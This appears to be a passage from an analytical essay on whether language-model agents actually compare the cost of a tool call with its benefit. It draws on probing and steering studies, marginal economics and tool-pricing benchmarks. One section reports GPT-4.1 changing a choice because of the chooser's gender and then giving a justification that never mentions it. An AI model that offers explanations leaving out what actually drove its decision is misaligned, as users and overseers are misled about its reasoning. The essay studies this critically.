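Mismatches ranged from 26.5% to 54.0% in arithmetic and from 30.8% to 41.8% on factual questions. Some of these may not be mistakes. The calculator was free, so Qwen3-8B lost little by using it on problems it could have solved alone. The definition of needing a tool is also strict, since a model that answers correctly in nine of ten attempts still counts as needing it. With five attempts instead of ten, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool fell from 32% to 26%.

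Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The probe for calls scored at least 0.4 across many layers and token positions on both arithmetic and factual questions. The probe for need did the same on arithmetic questions for most models, but it reached 0.4 at far fewer layers and positions on factual questions.

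In the late layers, at the last token of the question, just before the model starts its output, the two probes' weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine similarity was −0.018 for arithmetic questions and 0.026 for factual ones, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. The researchers also compared the need, the probe's reading and the model's action for each question. In the most common error, the probe's reading was correct but the model then took the wrong action.

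They call this a knowing-doing gap, a difference between what a model correctly states or represents and what it then does. Behavioural studies report similar gaps between models' written judgments and their actions. Here, the probe is the only evidence that the model "knows".

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

The probe may instead be detecting how hard a question is. The arithmetic set mixed 13 families of problems, from sums like 21 + 59 to products like 867 × 671. Models fail more often on the harder families, so a probe that detected long expressions or large factors could predict need without detecting any judgment the model makes about its own ability.

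Cheng and colleagues' results fit this alternative. They note that arithmetic problems have surface cues to their difficulty while factual questions have few, and the probe did worse on the factual questions. The alternative is also consistent with the need labels differing between models, because each model had its own probe, which could have learned a different cutoff on the same scale of difficulty. They do not report a classifier trained on the question text alone, which would show how well surface cues predict the need labels.

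The finding that most errors came after a correct probe reading also doesn't establish that the model knew the actual need. The researchers trained the probe to predict actual need, so its reading is usually correct by design. If a probe predicted need perfectly, every error would count as a failure to act on knowledge, even if the probe had only counted digits.

The two directions were nearly unrelated, which is unsurprising given how weakly their labels were correlated. In the study's arithmetic counts, the correlation between needing a tool and calling it was only −0.07 to 0.22, depending on the model. Separate probes for such labels would tend to have different weights whether or not the model had assessed its own ability.

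Software used the probe to control Qwen3-8B's tool calls, forcing a call when the probe predicted that the model needed the tool and blocking it otherwise. The mismatch rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. The probe's information can therefore improve decisions about tool use, but the software made these decisions, not the model, and a good classifier of the question text might have helped too.

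Steering along the direction for need would be a better test. If the model uses an estimate of its need for a tool to decide whether to call it, changing that estimate should change how often it calls the tool. Cheng and colleagues steered only along the direction for calls, and this corrected between 66% and 100% of the mismatched cases they tried. They argue that steering along the direction for need would not be meaningful because no output directly shows the model's estimate, but the test only requires observing the tool calls.

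Models may still represent more about their chances of answering correctly than how hard a question looks. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balanced its examples by difficulty and could still predict from the first few reasoning tokens whether the answer would be correct. Cheng and colleagues could add a similar control by comparing questions from one family, or questions that one model can solve and another can't. For now, their evidence supports the claim that the hidden state contains information that predicts whether the model needs the tool, but it doesn't establish that the model knows it needs the tool.

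### Beliefs and choices in games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) included the kind of baseline that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play three kinds of game with hidden information. In the simplest, the model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent who played each move with a fixed probability. The researchers used probes to try to recover hidden facts, such as those probabilities, from the model's internal state just before it chose, and they also asked the models to state the same facts.

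The probes were more accurate than the models' reports in four of five comparisons. The exception was a secret word in a party game, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe. They also trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. Its accuracy was near chance when predicting a game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. The probe did much better, so the hidden state contained information the model had worked out from the prompt.

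In the repeated games, the best response to the decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play about 95% of the time. This shows that the models played poorly, but it is weaker evidence that they had good beliefs and ignored them. The predictor trained on raw information recovered the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, which it did for no other target, because that strategy is close to a count of past moves. The models may therefore have failed to use the history they were given. Their play also fell short of the best response to the estimates they gave in words. This is better evidence of a gap between the models' beliefs and their play, since the models produced those estimates themselves.

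Steering the models toward a particular belief about the opponent moved their play closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that such effects may be weak because the model converts its beliefs into actions badly, or because the probe captures only part of a richer representation. Some of the bad play occurred because the models favoured whichever action was labelled A. The prompt also asked for a single letter, so these models could not reason in writing. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

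### Probes for value and cost

To decide whether another search is worthwhile, an agent needs to estimate how good each option is. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for such estimates in three open models. In a grid maze, they defined a move's value by how close it brought the agent to the goal on the part of the map the agent had seen. In a simulated web shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the final reward, which depended on how well the purchase matched the customer's request.

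The probes usually ranked the options correctly, even in maze positions where a wall made a simple measure of distance give the wrong answer. In 34% to 58% of maze decisions, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The same happened in 40% to 44% of shop decisions. The models picked the better product only about half the time, so a probe trained on the right answers could beat them without being very accurate.

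Although the probe's direction was good for reading value, steering along it had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with a second set of directions, learned from how the hidden state changes when the options' values change. Steering along these directions in later layers made the models more likely to choose the option that the probe favoured, while scrambled versions of the directions did not reliably do so. In the shop, this steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

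Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, come closer to the economics of search. They calculated the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning the true state $s$ before choosing an action $a$:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a V(s,a)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\left[V(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose two suppliers are equally likely to be the right one, and choosing correctly is worth $10 and choosing wrongly is worth nothing. Guessing is worth $5 on average, so an agent should pay at most $5 to find out which supplier is right.

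In their experiment, gpt-oss-20b moved through a maze with a locked door. The researchers decoded its beliefs about where it was and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. But those values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also calculated the value of information themselves and did not test whether the model had made a similar calculation.

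Interventions by Okcu and colleagues show why a null result from steering should be interpreted carefully. Adding a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct always switched its preferred move when it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. Steering the activations produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random vector. The added sentence must also have acted through the activations, so the researchers had evidently not found the right ones to edit.

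No published study appears to probe a tool-using agent for the price of a tool call or the expected benefit of another one. Distance to a goal and the quality of a purchase are values, but neither study compared them with a fee.

A probe alone could not show that the pump agent compares the fee with the likely saving. If the hidden state contained the two amounts separately, a linear probe could subtract one from the other through its own weights and appear to find a net benefit that the model had never calculated. To test for the comparison, the researcher would have to change the model's internal representation of the fee without changing the prompt, then see whether the agent stopped at a different point.

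## What would count as genuine marginal optimisation

In economics, marginal analysis means comparing the extra benefit of one more unit of an activity with its extra cost. To test whether an agent weighs the likely benefit of another search against its cost, an analyst first has to work out when an optimising agent would stop searching.

### The rule for buying information

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each search costs $c$. If $q_k$ is the probability of a correct answer after $k$ searches, the marginal rule is to search again when

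$$q_{k+1} - q_k > c$$

The table applies the rule to an invented example in which an agent's accuracy rises from 0.40 with no searches to 0.76 with four. The payoff is accuracy minus the total cost of the searches.

| Searches | Accuracy | Gain from the last search | Payoff at 0.05 per search | Payoff at 0.12 per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 | **0.48** |
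| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

At a price of 0.05 per search, the agent should stop after two searches, because the second adds 0.10 but the third adds only 0.04. At a price of 0.12, it should stop after one, because the second adds less than its price.

An agent that always searches twice, whatever the price, behaves optimally at a price of 0.05. If its trace contains the statement "a third search is not worth its cost", that statement is true. At 0.12 the agent still searches twice, which is one search too many. The mistake lowers its payoff only from 0.48 to 0.46, so a researcher who measured payoffs instead of counting searches could easily miss it.

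The experiment must also compare prices at which the best number of searches differs. Two searches are optimal at any price between 0.04 and 0.10, so comparing 0.05 with 0.09 could not distinguish the habit from the rule.

### What a result could change

The accuracies in the table are averages over many questions. On any one question, the value of another search depends on what the agent already believes, because information is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. If $r$ is the result of the search, $a$ the answer the agent gives and $V(s,a)$ the payoff from that answer when the truth is $s$, the value of the information is

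$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(s,a) \mid r\right]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(s,a)\right]$$

The formula that Okcu and colleagues used for perfect information is the special case in which the result reveals the truth.

Suppose an agent has to name the cheaper of two suppliers, A and B, and is 70% sure that it is A. A search gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the result is A, the agent keeps its answer. If the result is B, the probability of B rises to 63%, so the agent switches. The search raises the agent's chance of being right from 70% to 80%, so it is worth 0.10.

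If the agent starts out 90% sure of A, then A is still 69% likely after a result that points to B. The agent would answer A either way, so this search has no value.

An optimising agent will therefore stop early on some questions and search longer on others, even if the fee never changes. An agent that always makes exactly two searches could have the same average, so the average alone would not distinguish them.

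### When one step is not enough

An agent can also choose wrongly if it compares only the next search's benefit with its cost. Suppose each search costs 0.05, and the first would raise accuracy by 0.02 and the second by a further 0.30. The first might find the name of a manufacturer's catalogue, and the second the price listed in it. The agent should run both searches, because together they add 0.32 for a cost of 0.10. But an agent that looked only one step ahead would never start, because the first search adds less than it costs.

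The full rule compares stopping after $t$ searches with every longer plan, and continues if any of them pays:

$$\max_{k>t}\left[(q_k - q_t) - c\,(k-t)\right] > 0$$

The one-step rule gives the same answer as planning ahead when every search costs the same and adds no more than the one before, as in the table. In other cases, both the agent and the analyst can go wrong by relying on it. An agent that pays for an unpromising search may be planning ahead, and an agent that writes "another search is not worth its cost" may have calculated correctly for the next search but still stopped too soon.

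Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, work out both versions for software that decides how many tools to give an agent. The software starts with a list of tools ranked by relevance and takes the first few. The payoff from a set of tools $A$ is

$$U(A) = v(A) - \lambda \sum_{j \in A} c_j$$

where $v(A)$ is the value of the task with those tools, $c_j$ is the cost of tool $j$, and $\lambda$ converts costs into units of task value. If $V_t$ is the expected task value with the first $t$ tools, adding the next tool and then stopping is at least as good as stopping now when

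$$\frac{V_{t+1} - V_t}{c_j} \ge \lambda$$

Feng and colleagues train their software by comparing the current set of tools with the best longer set. They need to consider longer sets because, in their main experiments, a set is worth 1 if it contains every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise. If two required tools are missing, adding one leaves the value at 0 until the other is added too.

Under this payoff, confidence is also a poor guide to stopping. Suppose the current set is 70% likely to be complete. The next tool is worth buying at 0.05 if there is a 20% chance that it is the only one missing, but not if the chance is 2%. The agent's confidence in the current set is the same in both cases. So if the stated reason for stopping in a trace is "I am confident enough", the trace describes a confidence threshold rather than a comparison of gains with costs.

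Relevance has the same weakness once tools differ in price. Suppose one tool would add 0.30 to the value of a task and cost 0.40, while another would add 0.20 and cost 0.10. Only the cheaper tool is worth having, but the expensive one ranks higher on value, so any cutoff that includes the cheaper tool also includes the expensive one. Feng and colleagues prove that, if the tools' values add up, no rule based on such scores alone can make the right choice here.

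In practice the errors were often small. On 67 retail tasks with very unequal costs, the software earned an average payoff of 0.298, against 0.267 for a well-tuned cutoff on relevance scores, and chance could explain the difference. The advantage was clearer on 639 office tasks (0.660 against 0.626). When costs were both high and very unequal, four simple rules that needed no training earned 0.100 to 0.212 less on the retail tasks.

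None of this is evidence that language models optimise, because a separate classifier made the decisions. It also fixed the set of tools before any of them ran, so it could not respond to what they returned. The experiment is more useful as a warning about benchmarks. The best number of tools for a retail task ranged from three to seven, but Feng and colleagues could calculate it only from annotations listing the required tools, which an agent doesn't have. A fair test compares the agent's choice with the best one given what it could have known, which may differ from the choice that turned out best.

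### Firms that denied marginal reasoning

Economists have already argued about whether people who don't describe their decisions in marginal terms might follow the marginal rule anyway. In the standard theory, a firm hires workers until the last one adds no more to revenue than the wage, so a higher wage means fewer workers. *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems* (Lester, 1946) attacked this theory from the point of view of the individual firm. The dispute that followed was partly about questionnaires mailed to businesses, and partly about findings that their demand for labour hardly responded to wages.

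Fritz Machlup replied in the same journal that year. In *Marginal Analysis and Empirical Research*, he argued that the empirical tests had not disproved the theory, and that a firm that tries to maximise profit must by implication try to equate marginal cost with marginal revenue. The implication is sound, but it leaves open whether the firm is maximising profit.

Machlup's better-known argument compared managers to drivers overtaking on a highway. A full theory of overtaking would have the driver estimate the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, then calculate whether there was time to pass. Real drivers size up the situation without calculating. Critics who showed that managers could not calculate marginal costs had therefore not refuted marginal theory, because it can describe the results without anyone doing the calculation.

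Two decades later, Machlup (1967) complained in *Theories of the Firm* that readers had missed a limit of the analogy. The theory predicts that traffic will slow down in fog, but it can't predict that a particular driver will. It explains the behaviour of large numbers of drivers, so if only a few cars are on the road, researchers have to study the individual drivers.

This limit matters for language models because a thousand runs of one agent are more like a thousand trips by one driver than one trip each by a thousand drivers. If that driver never slows down for fog, averaging over the trips won't show any slowing. Machlup's defence of marginal theory therefore gives little support to a claim that one agent optimises.

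Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) made the more famous version of the argument. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. Nobody thinks he works through them, but he would not be an expert unless he could somehow reach much the same result. Critics had objected that businessmen did not seem as logical as marginal theory portrayed them. Friedman answered that descriptive accuracy was the wrong test of an assumption, and that a completely realistic theory would be useless.

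The billiards argument works because players who miss their shots don't become experts. Training could filter language models in a similar way, but only if it penalised wasted tool calls. A developer who rewarded correct answers and didn't penalise searches would have no reason to expect the agent to act as if it weighed whether each search was worth making.

Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, challenged the idea that the truth of a theory's assumptions is largely irrelevant. The agent that always searches twice shows why the assumptions can matter. It acts exactly as if it were optimising at any price between 0.04 and 0.10, so a user who pays only those prices can safely predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimises. That prediction fails when the price rises to 0.12, and only someone who knew how the agent decides could have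 foreseen the failure.

### Orderly demand from random choices

In 1962, Gary Becker tried to derive the law of demand without assuming that people are rational, as Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*. Under this law, people buy less of a good when its relative price rises. When a good becomes more expensive, people can no longer afford some of the combinations of goods they used to buy, so average purchases of it fall even if people choose at random from what they can still afford. Peck (2006) later proved that average demand slopes downward whatever the probability distribution of the random choices.

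A budget limit alone can also make an agent search less when searches cost more. Suppose an agent has an allowance of 1.00 and picks its number of searches at random, from zero to the most it can afford. At 0.05 per search, it can afford up to 20 and makes 10 on average. At 0.20, it can afford up to five and makes 2.5 on average. Its searching falls by three quarters, although it never compares the cost of a search with the benefit.

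Fewer searches at higher prices do not by themselves show that an agent is optimising. To test whether the limited allowance explains the result, the researcher can make the allowance large enough that the agent never runs out, or compare the agent with a random chooser that has the same allowance. Peck points out that Becker's argument covers one individual who makes many random choices, which is a fair description of an agent sampled many times.

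Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really got rid of rationality, because he still assumed that consumers take prices as given. The objection is serious for a theory of markets, where prices must result from someone's decisions, but it has little force in an experiment on an agent, because the researcher sets the prices.

### When the words are there and the behaviour may not be

Lester and Machlup argued about managers who did not describe their decisions in marginal terms. Machlup thought these managers might follow the marginal rule anyway. Language models present the opposite problem, because a model often writes a marginal analysis but may not follow the rule.

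Machlup and Friedman gave good reasons for not treating a manager's account of a decision as a refutation of marginal theory. The same reasons apply to treating a model's account as confirmation. If a manager can equate marginal cost and marginal revenue without ever mentioning them, then a model's mentioning them at every step doesn't show that it equates them.

### Testing choices without asking for reasons

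Economists can study what people want without relying on what they say. In the revealed-preference approach, they look at choices made under different prices and ask whether any single ranking of the options could explain them all. One pair of choices can be enough to show that no ranking could.

Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on web searches and database lookups, and more of either is always better. When searches cost $1 and lookups $2, it buys two searches and four lookups, which uses the whole $10. It could have had four searches and two lookups for $8, so it apparently prefers the first combination. When the prices swap, the agent buys four searches and two lookups for $10, although two searches and four lookups would have cost $8. No fixed ranking of the two combinations is consistent with both choices.

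With a language model, one such pair might just reflect random token sampling, so researchers have to compare choice probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) did this for twelve models. Each prompt offered two investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model had to reply with a single letter. For models with downloadable weights, the researchers read the model's scores for each letter directly. For the others, they estimated the probabilities mostly from repeated samples.

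The formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities has the same form as the logit model, which economists use to describe choices that are partly random. In the logit model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster treat the language model's scores as the utilities. The match is exact, but it would also hold for a choice between "the" and "a", so it can't show that a language model has preferences. As they acknowledge, whether it does depends on whether the scores stay consistent across prompts.

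They measured consistency in several ways, each on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Treats identical options alike | Prefers higher return with lower risk | Ranks three options without a cycle | Ignores a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
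| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.301 |

All twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. They rarely ranked portfolios in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst on this measure, and the other eleven scored at least 0.957.

The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. In one test, options A and B were the same portfolio, so each letter should have been equally likely, but most models strongly favoured one. In another, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, which should have left the odds between the original two unchanged. Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to those odds shifting by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1's 0.920 to a shift of about 17%.

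Buchanan and Foster argue correctly that favouring one letter has no economic consequence when both portfolios are the same, but the same bias can tip a choice between two nearly equal portfolios. They presented most menus in both orders and averaged out the effect of position before scoring the other tests. The perfect scores therefore describe corrected preferences, not the uncorrected ones a user gets from a single prompt. This matters especially for stopping decisions, because an agent at the margin is close to indifferent between stopping and going on.

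The researchers also estimated each model's attitude to risk, using the utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, with estimates from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Take a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10%. On these estimates, Qwen3-8B would prefer the risky portfolio and Ministral 3 the safe one.

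None of the models wrote any reasoning before choosing, yet their choices were mostly orderly, so a model can make choices that look economically sensible without writing out a cost-benefit analysis. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 on the choices implied by a particular attitude to risk, and the model's choices then closely matched that attitude. Training can evidently produce a consistent preference without teaching the model to deliberate about it. These experiments don't test whether written reasoning would make the choices more consistent.

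### Stated principles and actual choices

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) measured the gap between how often models endorsed a principle in general and how often they chose according to it in particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han wrote 23 general questions on topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, with ten paraphrases of each. They then gave the models concrete scenarios in which each option corresponded to one of the principles.

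The gap averaged 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it did take sides in the scenarios.

Some of these gaps are not contradictions. One general question asked whether "people" prioritise looks over money when choosing a partner, while the scenario asked the model to choose a partner as a character. A model can believe one thing about people in general and choose differently for one person. In another case, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, but would not have a car swerve to save five people if it would hit two others. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from its principle, but the number of people harmed had doubled, and one would expect an agent that weighs harms to change its choice as the harm increases.

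The dating scenario contains stronger evidence. GPT-4.1 picked the more attractive partner with the lower income when the chooser was a man called Peter, but the partner with the higher income when the chooser was a woman called Kate with the same looks and salary. The two scenarios differed only in the names and sexes of the people, so something in that difference changed the choice. As in the hint tests, the model's explanation sounded sensible but left out this influence. When asked to justify the second choice, it talked about compatibility and financial stability and never mentioned gender.

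### Why consistency does not identify the process

An agent that always buys two searches, as long as it can afford them, passes any revealed-preference test of how many searches it buys, because a single ranking with "two searches" at the top explains all its choices. An agent that simply likes searching and always buys as many searches as it can also passes. These tests can show that choices are consistent, but choices made from habit, or from a preference for something the user never wanted, can be consistent too.

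Econometricians call this difficulty an identification problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. Suppose an agent makes two searches at a price of 0.05 and one at 0.12. It may have compared gains with costs, or it may equally have learned a rule of thumb from examples in its training, such as "search twice when it's cheap and once when it's expensive". Both explanations predict the same choices at these two prices, so more data at the same prices would not distinguish them.

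Testing the model under new conditions can distinguish the rule of thumb from marginal optimisation. The rule might give the wrong answer if each search became twice as informative, or if the user stated the price in an unfamiliar currency. But a more elaborate set of rules could still give the right answers in those cases, and behaviour alone can never rule out every such set. Evidence about the process has to come from interventions, such as changing the model's internal representation of the fee, as described earlier.

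Inconsistent choices don't show that an agent makes no comparison at all. A model could correctly calculate the gain from another search but be biased towards the first option on the list. Its choices would then fail a consistency test near the margin but still respond to large changes in price. How much choices change with price is therefore usually more informative than whether they pass a consistency test.

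### What an optimiser's choices must do

Behavioural tests are still useful despite these difficulties, because genuine optimisation should lead to behaviour that a habit or a stock phrase often wouldn't. In a fair test, the agent must know how much each search is likely to help, either because the researcher has told it or because it has had a chance to learn. Otherwise, an agent that searches too much may only be too optimistic about searching. The researcher must also state what a correct answer is worth, since an agent that values being right very highly will sensibly search for longer.

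With those conditions in place, the agent in the earlier table should behave as follows:

- Its searching responds to the price. It makes two searches at 0.05, one at 0.12 and none above 0.20, even with an allowance that would pay for many more. It makes the same number at 0.05 and 0.09, because no threshold lies between them.
- Its searching responds to the expected benefit. If a correct answer becomes worth 2 and searches still cost 0.05, the third search gains 0.08 and the agent should buy it. If the price doubles as well, it should go back to two.
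- Its searching responds to the evidence. With the two suppliers, it should pay 0.05 for another search when it is 70% sure of the answer and refuse when it is 90% sure. Money it has already spent should make no difference unless it is about to run out.
- Its searching does not respond to irrelevant wording. It should stop at the same point whether the prompt gives the price as "$0.05" or "five cents", and whichever tool comes first in the list. Adding a tool that is both worse and more expensive than the others should change nothing.

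## Testing whether tool use responds to prices and budgets

To test whether an agent's tool use responds to costs, researchers give each tool a price, then vary the price or the agent's budget while keeping the task the same. They compare the agent's choices with the best choices they can calculate.

The marginal rule applies when each call has a price, whereas a budget only limits total spending. If unspent money is worth nothing, the agent should keep making calls within its budget as long as they help at all, and a larger budget should change its behaviour only if the old one prevented useful calls. An experiment that varies only the budget can therefore show whether an agent takes account of a limit, but not whether it follows the marginal rule.

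Accuracy alone is misleading in both kinds of test, because an agent that always buys the most expensive tool may be very accurate.

### Choosing among priced tools

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, adapted 304 tasks from existing question sets and attached a price, in abstract units, to each action:

| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Inspect a tool | 4 |
| Look for available tools | 8 |
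| Search local documents by keyword | 18 |
| Read a document | 22 |
| Search the web | 70 |
| Commission deep research | 260 |
| Call a human expert | 520 |

Each task also has a budget. In one, the agent has 90 units to find out who introduced a 14th-century notation system, and it can find the answer in a local document for 82 units. In another, it has 480 units to identify the comics brand mentioned in a song from a 1977 album. The local documents aren't enough for this task, but the agent can answer it for 322 units by a route that includes deep research. A run counts as a strict success if the agent answers correctly, consults evidence where the task requires it, and stays within the budget.

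Two scripted agents that always escalated to expensive tools achieved strict success on 76.3% and 73.0% of tasks. The scripts received the correct answer once they had bought the right tool, so their scores show only what their spending policy allows. To detect agents that always escalate, the researchers split the tasks into 222 from families where paying more is often necessary and 82 where the agent should save. An agent's "economic consistency" is the lower of its two success rates. The two scripts scored only 12.2% and 0% on this measure.

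Three language models chose among the priced tools:

| Agent | All tasks | Tasks that often need spending | Tasks that reward saving | Economic consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0% | 30% | 7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 22% | 6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4% | 5% | 3.6% |

Sonnet exceeded the budget on 74% of the 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, and Gemini did so on 99%. GPT-5.4 spent little, mostly because it gave up or answered without looking anything up. It never used deep research on the 115 tasks that required it.

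These scores reflect both poor spending decisions and failures to find the answer, so the researchers also varied the budget. They gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units on those 115 tasks, and only the last two covered the 322-unit route. Its use of deep research rose from no tasks to one and then three (about 3%). An agent that considered its budget and expected deep research to help would have increased its use much more.

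GPT-5.4 may not have expected deep research to help, though. It made no tool calls in 64% to 79% of these runs, so in those runs it had no evidence about whether the cheap tools would be enough. A larger budget barely affected its choices, but this doesn't show that the model compared the benefit of deep research with its price and got the comparison wrong.

On the 72 questions that needed only cheap evidence, all three models spent more as the budget grew. Gemini's average spending rose from 116 units to 248, and its use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4%. Wu, Gong and colleagues call this response misdirected, and they are right if unspent units are worth something. But the strict success score doesn't penalize spending within the budget, so Gemini's extra purchases could lower its score only if they took it over the limit.

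The economic consistency measure has a similar gap. One script scored 100% on the 222 tasks in the first group, although 53 of them needed only a cheap model. The measure therefore detects wasteful spending mainly in the other group.

The study ran each task only once at each budget, so it gives little idea of how much the choices vary by chance. It also tested command-line agents, which did far better on economic consistency. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached 53.6%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 49.5%. But the researchers calculated these agents' costs afterwards, from running time and the number of files changed, and every run stayed under the limit, so the scores measure correct answers and give no evidence about how the agents choose when tools have prices.

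GPT-5.4 can respond strongly to prices in other settings. In *PriceBench* (2026), where models choose among travel bookings, it was the most price-sensitive model, with a coefficient of −7.02 on the logarithm of price. In a standard logit model, that means a 10% higher price roughly halves the odds of choosing an option. The weakest significant response, from Qwen3 30B-A3B, was −0.40, which means the same increase would lower the odds by about 4%. The model is given a booking's price and quality, but it has to estimate the benefit of a search. This could explain why GPT-5.4 responds to booking prices but hardly at all to a tool budget.

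### Which calls were worth making

To find out whether a particular call was worthwhile, a researcher can run the same question with and without the tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, did this with seven models, a web search tool and a calculator. If $s^{\text{tool}}(x)$ and $s^{\text{none}}(x)$ are a model's scores on question $x$ with and without the tool, the value of the call is

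$$\Delta(x) = s^{\text{tool}}(x) - s^{\text{none}}(x)$$

They then let the model decide whether to use tools, and compared its tool calls with the choices that would have scored best in hindsight. In a separate run that did not mention tools, they asked the model whether it needed help. The table shows four of the models on one task, describing 500 people, things and other entities mentioned in real chat logs. The percentages are the shares of questions on which the model searched.

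| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was deciding question by question whether to search. GPT-OSS-120B did, but it searched about half as often as it should have. When its unaided description was already good, searching made the description worse in 32% of cases.

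The models' statements about needing help did not reliably predict their tool calls. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying that it didn't.

The hindsight column overstates how much better the models could have done, because it takes the higher of two scores that both vary by chance. If two independent attempts are each right 85% of the time, at least one will be right 98% of the time, even if searching makes no difference. GPT-5.5's answers varied from run to run, and always searching improved its average score by only 0.01. Much of its apparent shortfall of 0.09 could therefore be luck that no agent could have predicted.

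The researchers also compared the models with the best use of a limited number of calls. For a budget of $K$ calls, the best allocation uses them on the $K$ questions with the largest positive gains. For the model's allocation, they kept the first $K$ questions on which it had called the tool. The models fell well short, but this comparison puts them at a disadvantage. A model that sees one question at a time can't know whether a better use for the call will come later, and its first $K$ calls don't show which questions it would have prioritized. Two other findings are more informative. Models often exceeded budgets stated in the prompt, and information about costs sometimes made their decisions worse.

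### Searching after the answer is in hand

Agents can also waste calls by continuing too long. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,188 questions. Half had no answer, such as who won a World Cup that has not yet taken place, and the right response to those was to decline. For each successful run by six of the models, the researchers cut the sequence of searches short to find the fewest searches that still led to the right response.

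The models made 0.620 searches per question on average when 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. The excess ranged from 43% for Mistral-Small-24B to 85% for Llama-3.3-70B. These percentages are large partly because the models needed so few searches, and the average excess was only about one search for every four questions. The standard is also unrealistically strict, because it counts a second search as unnecessary whenever the model's guess after the first was correct, even though checking an uncertain guess may be sensible. Xie and colleagues prefer a different measure for their main results, partly because this one ignores questions that the model got wrong.

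More convincing evidence comes from an experiment that varied the maximum number of searches allowed to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Overall accuracy rose from 57.4% with no searches to 59.9% with one and 60.9% with up to three. It then stopped improving, and was 60.1% when the limit was 19. As the limit rose from zero to 19, the number of tokens used per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120, counting each search as 500 tokens. The extra searches also made the model less likely to decline questions that had no answer.

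Raising o4-mini's reasoning setting from low to high did not make it more economical. Its overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%, while the cost of a correct response nearly tripled. Some of that increase is the cost of the longer reasoning itself.

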